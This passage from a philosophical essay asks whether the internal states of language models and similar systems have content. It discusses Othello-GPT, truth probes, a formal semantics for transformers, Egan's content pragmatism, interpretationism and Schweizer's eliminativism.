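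Grzankowski compares two models. GPT-2 Small supplies "Mary" to finish a sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and John hands some milk to someone. Researchers found that it does this roughly by identifying the names, removing the one that appears twice and outputting the other. Grzankowski considers this pattern matching rather than linguistic competence, because the method doesn't use any information about giving. He is more impressed by Othello-GPT, whose predictions change appropriately when researchers alter its record of the board. Later work suggested that this record marks pieces as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. He takes this as a sign that careful experiments can narrow down what a state represents, though he leaves open exactly what Othello-GPT represents.

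The comparison is a good argument for looking inside models, but the Othello experiments don't fully meet Grzankowski's own standard. They show that the model uses certain states now, but Dretske's condition concerns why it came to use them. Researchers could get better evidence from copies of a model saved during training, which might show whether a state tracked the board before later layers began to rely on it.

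Williams and colleagues think philosophers can help researchers design such tests. They point out that researchers use "feature" both for a pattern inside a model and for a property of its input, which confuses vehicle with content. They also describe a useful exchange about belief that began when researchers trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether a sentence was true, and some described the result as the model's belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that the probes didn't generalize well, and that a state is a belief only if it leads the system to behave in ways appropriate to its content. Other researchers then built better datasets and tested whether changing the state changed the output.

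Requiring appropriate behavior improved the evidence, but that requirement is already stated in terms of content. It can help us test whether a state represents that Paris is north of Lyon, but it doesn't explain what gives the state that content. Landau and Keren recommend finding out which parts of a network use a state and how the state contributes to success and failure. We can describe the use without semantic terms, but we still need a nonsemantic account of success.

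### Assigning meanings to vectors

We can ask how the contents of a model's states would have to fit together without first asking what gives the states those contents. Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, develop a formal semantics for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and for similar systems. They separate the question of which meanings an interpretation assigns from the questions of whether a state really represents anything and what makes it do so. They answer only the first question, and they state that formal interpretation doesn't create content.

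In this semantics, a vector refers to an object, such as a token. Each position in the vector stands for a property, and the number there is that property's value for the object. Weights determine which properties a calculation preserves, replaces or combines, but they don't refer to objects.

Transformers repeatedly add the output of one step to the vector that went into it. Suppose the input is (2, 5) and its positions stand for properties P₁ and P₂. The output is (1, −3) and its positions stand for Q₁ and Q₂. Their sum is

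(2, 5) + (1, −3) = (3, 2).

In the standard case, Giunti and Garavaglia interpret the positions of the sum as Q₁ and Q₂. They treat the output as acting on the input, although adding the vectors in the other order gives the same numbers. The interpretation therefore depends on the vectors' roles in the network as well as the arithmetic.

This is useful because a theory that assigned contents to vectors one at a time might give contents that don't fit together from one layer to the next, and the formal semantics lets us check whether they do. But it doesn't explain why P₁ should be latitude rather than the frequency of some word, since the sum above is the same either way. Like the legend on Nadia's map, it assigns meanings without explaining what makes them correct. It also gives each position its own property, whereas many interpretability researchers think models spread features across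 many positions. Applying it to a real model might therefore require a different set of coordinates.

### If content is not there to be found

These projects make most sense if there is a fact about what a state represents. Some philosophers deny that there is such a fact, or think it depends on how we interpret the system.

Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* divides explanations in cognitive science into a "theory proper" and an "intentional gloss". The theory proper describes the vehicles, the mathematical function a system computes, how it computes it, and the relevant facts about its environment. According to one theory of reaching, the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. If the target is at (30, 20) and the hand is at (10, 5), the hand has to move by (20, 15). A sailor could use the same subtraction to plot a course. Egan considers it a gloss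 to say that these vectors represent a hand and a target, and the gloss helps people see how the calculation explains reaching.

Egan imagines a visual mechanism that responds to the edges of objects on Earth. An identical mechanism on another planet, where light behaves differently, responds to shadows. A textbook for both planets could describe the mechanism as representing "edgedows", a category that includes both. A naturalist could accept this description just as well as "edges" or "shadows", but it would be less helpful to readers on either planet. Egan concludes that no natural relation is likely to pick out a single content, and that the choice of content depends partly on what we want to explain.

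On this view, interpretability could give a complete explanation of the drone's flight without explaining content. The value of G17, the way the drone uses it and the positions of the cities explain why the drone reaches Paris. Saying that G17 represents that Paris is north of Lyon would be a gloss that makes the explanation easier to follow but no more complete.

Egan's critics dispute both parts of the view. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) argues that content does explain things in some areas of neuroscience. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, find it awkward to be a realist about vehicles but not about their content. If Shagrir is right about his electronic gate, we sometimes can't identify which function a network computes without referring to content.

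Egan's view faces a further difficulty because a gloss is something a person means. She applies the view to everyday talk about beliefs too, so the content of that person's thoughts would also depend on a gloss, which leads to a regress. A defender of her view could reply that producing a gloss is a causal process we can describe without mentioning content. This reply stops the regress, but only by giving up original intentionality as people usually understand it.

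Interpretationists think there are facts about content, and that a system believes and wants whatever the best interpretation of it assigns. Chalmers explains that Donald Davidson's version bases interpretation only on behavior, while Lewis's can use all the physical facts about a system. If Davidson is right, weights and activations can help us predict what a model would do, but they don't themselves determine its beliefs. If Lewis is right, they could help determine which interpretation is best.

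Internal facts might help because behavior often fits several interpretations. A drone that flies north from Lyon might want to reach Paris and believe that Paris is north, or it might want to reach Marseille and mistakenly believe that Marseille is north. Researchers could look for separate states that store the destination and the cities' latitudes, and change them one at a time.

Interpretationism could avoid circularity, even though "interpretation" is a semantic term, by defining an interpretation as a mathematical function that assigns a set of possible worlds to each belief and goal. The best interpretation would give the simplest successful predictions, assuming the system acts in ways that would achieve its goals if its beliefs were true. A belief is true if the actual world is in its set, so the definition doesn't require an interpreter with thoughts. The permutation argument remains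 a problem, because several assignments might predict the system's behavior equally well. An interpretationist could add a preference for natural properties or accept that some contents are indeterminate.

In *The Elimination of Meaning in Computational Theories of Mind*, Schweizer argues that computational explanations should leave out content altogether, because a computation runs on the form of its symbols and content adds nothing to the explanation. In *Conceptual Inversion and the Symbol Grounding Problem*, he argues that adding causes and history doesn't help explain what symbols are about. If someone swaps two identical objects without our noticing, our sensory input stays the same, so nothing in it picks out one rather than the other. He thinks real aboutness would require something like an arrow from the mind to its object, but natural influences run from the object to the mind.

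These arguments seem too quick. The temperature of a gas isn't an additional cause that pushes its molecules around, but we have no reason to deny that temperature exists. Philosophers who appeal to history think a state's history determines which object it is about, just as a $100 bill's origin makes it genuine. They don't claim that the state itself reveals which object caused it. Schweizer would reply that such theories explain only a weak, practical kind of representation. If real aboutness requires an arrow, he is right, but then Nadia's belief isn't really about Paris either. He accepts this consequence for mental states, but allows that words in a public language refer to things through shared use and direct contact with the world.

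Chalmers gives a different reason to keep content. He agrees that an algorithmic description may predict a system's actions better, but he thinks it may be too complicated for people to understand and may miss general patterns. The drone's flights from Lyon, Marseille and Nice might involve different numbers and motor movements, yet we can explain them all by its goal of reaching Paris and its information about where Paris is.

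If Schweizer is right, interpretability researchers can still find out how a model works and use labels as shorthand. Some labels would be misleading, even though researchers couldn't be wrong about what a state is really about. For example, "coffee" would be a bad name for the feature that responds to "coffin", because people would expect it to respond to the wrong words.
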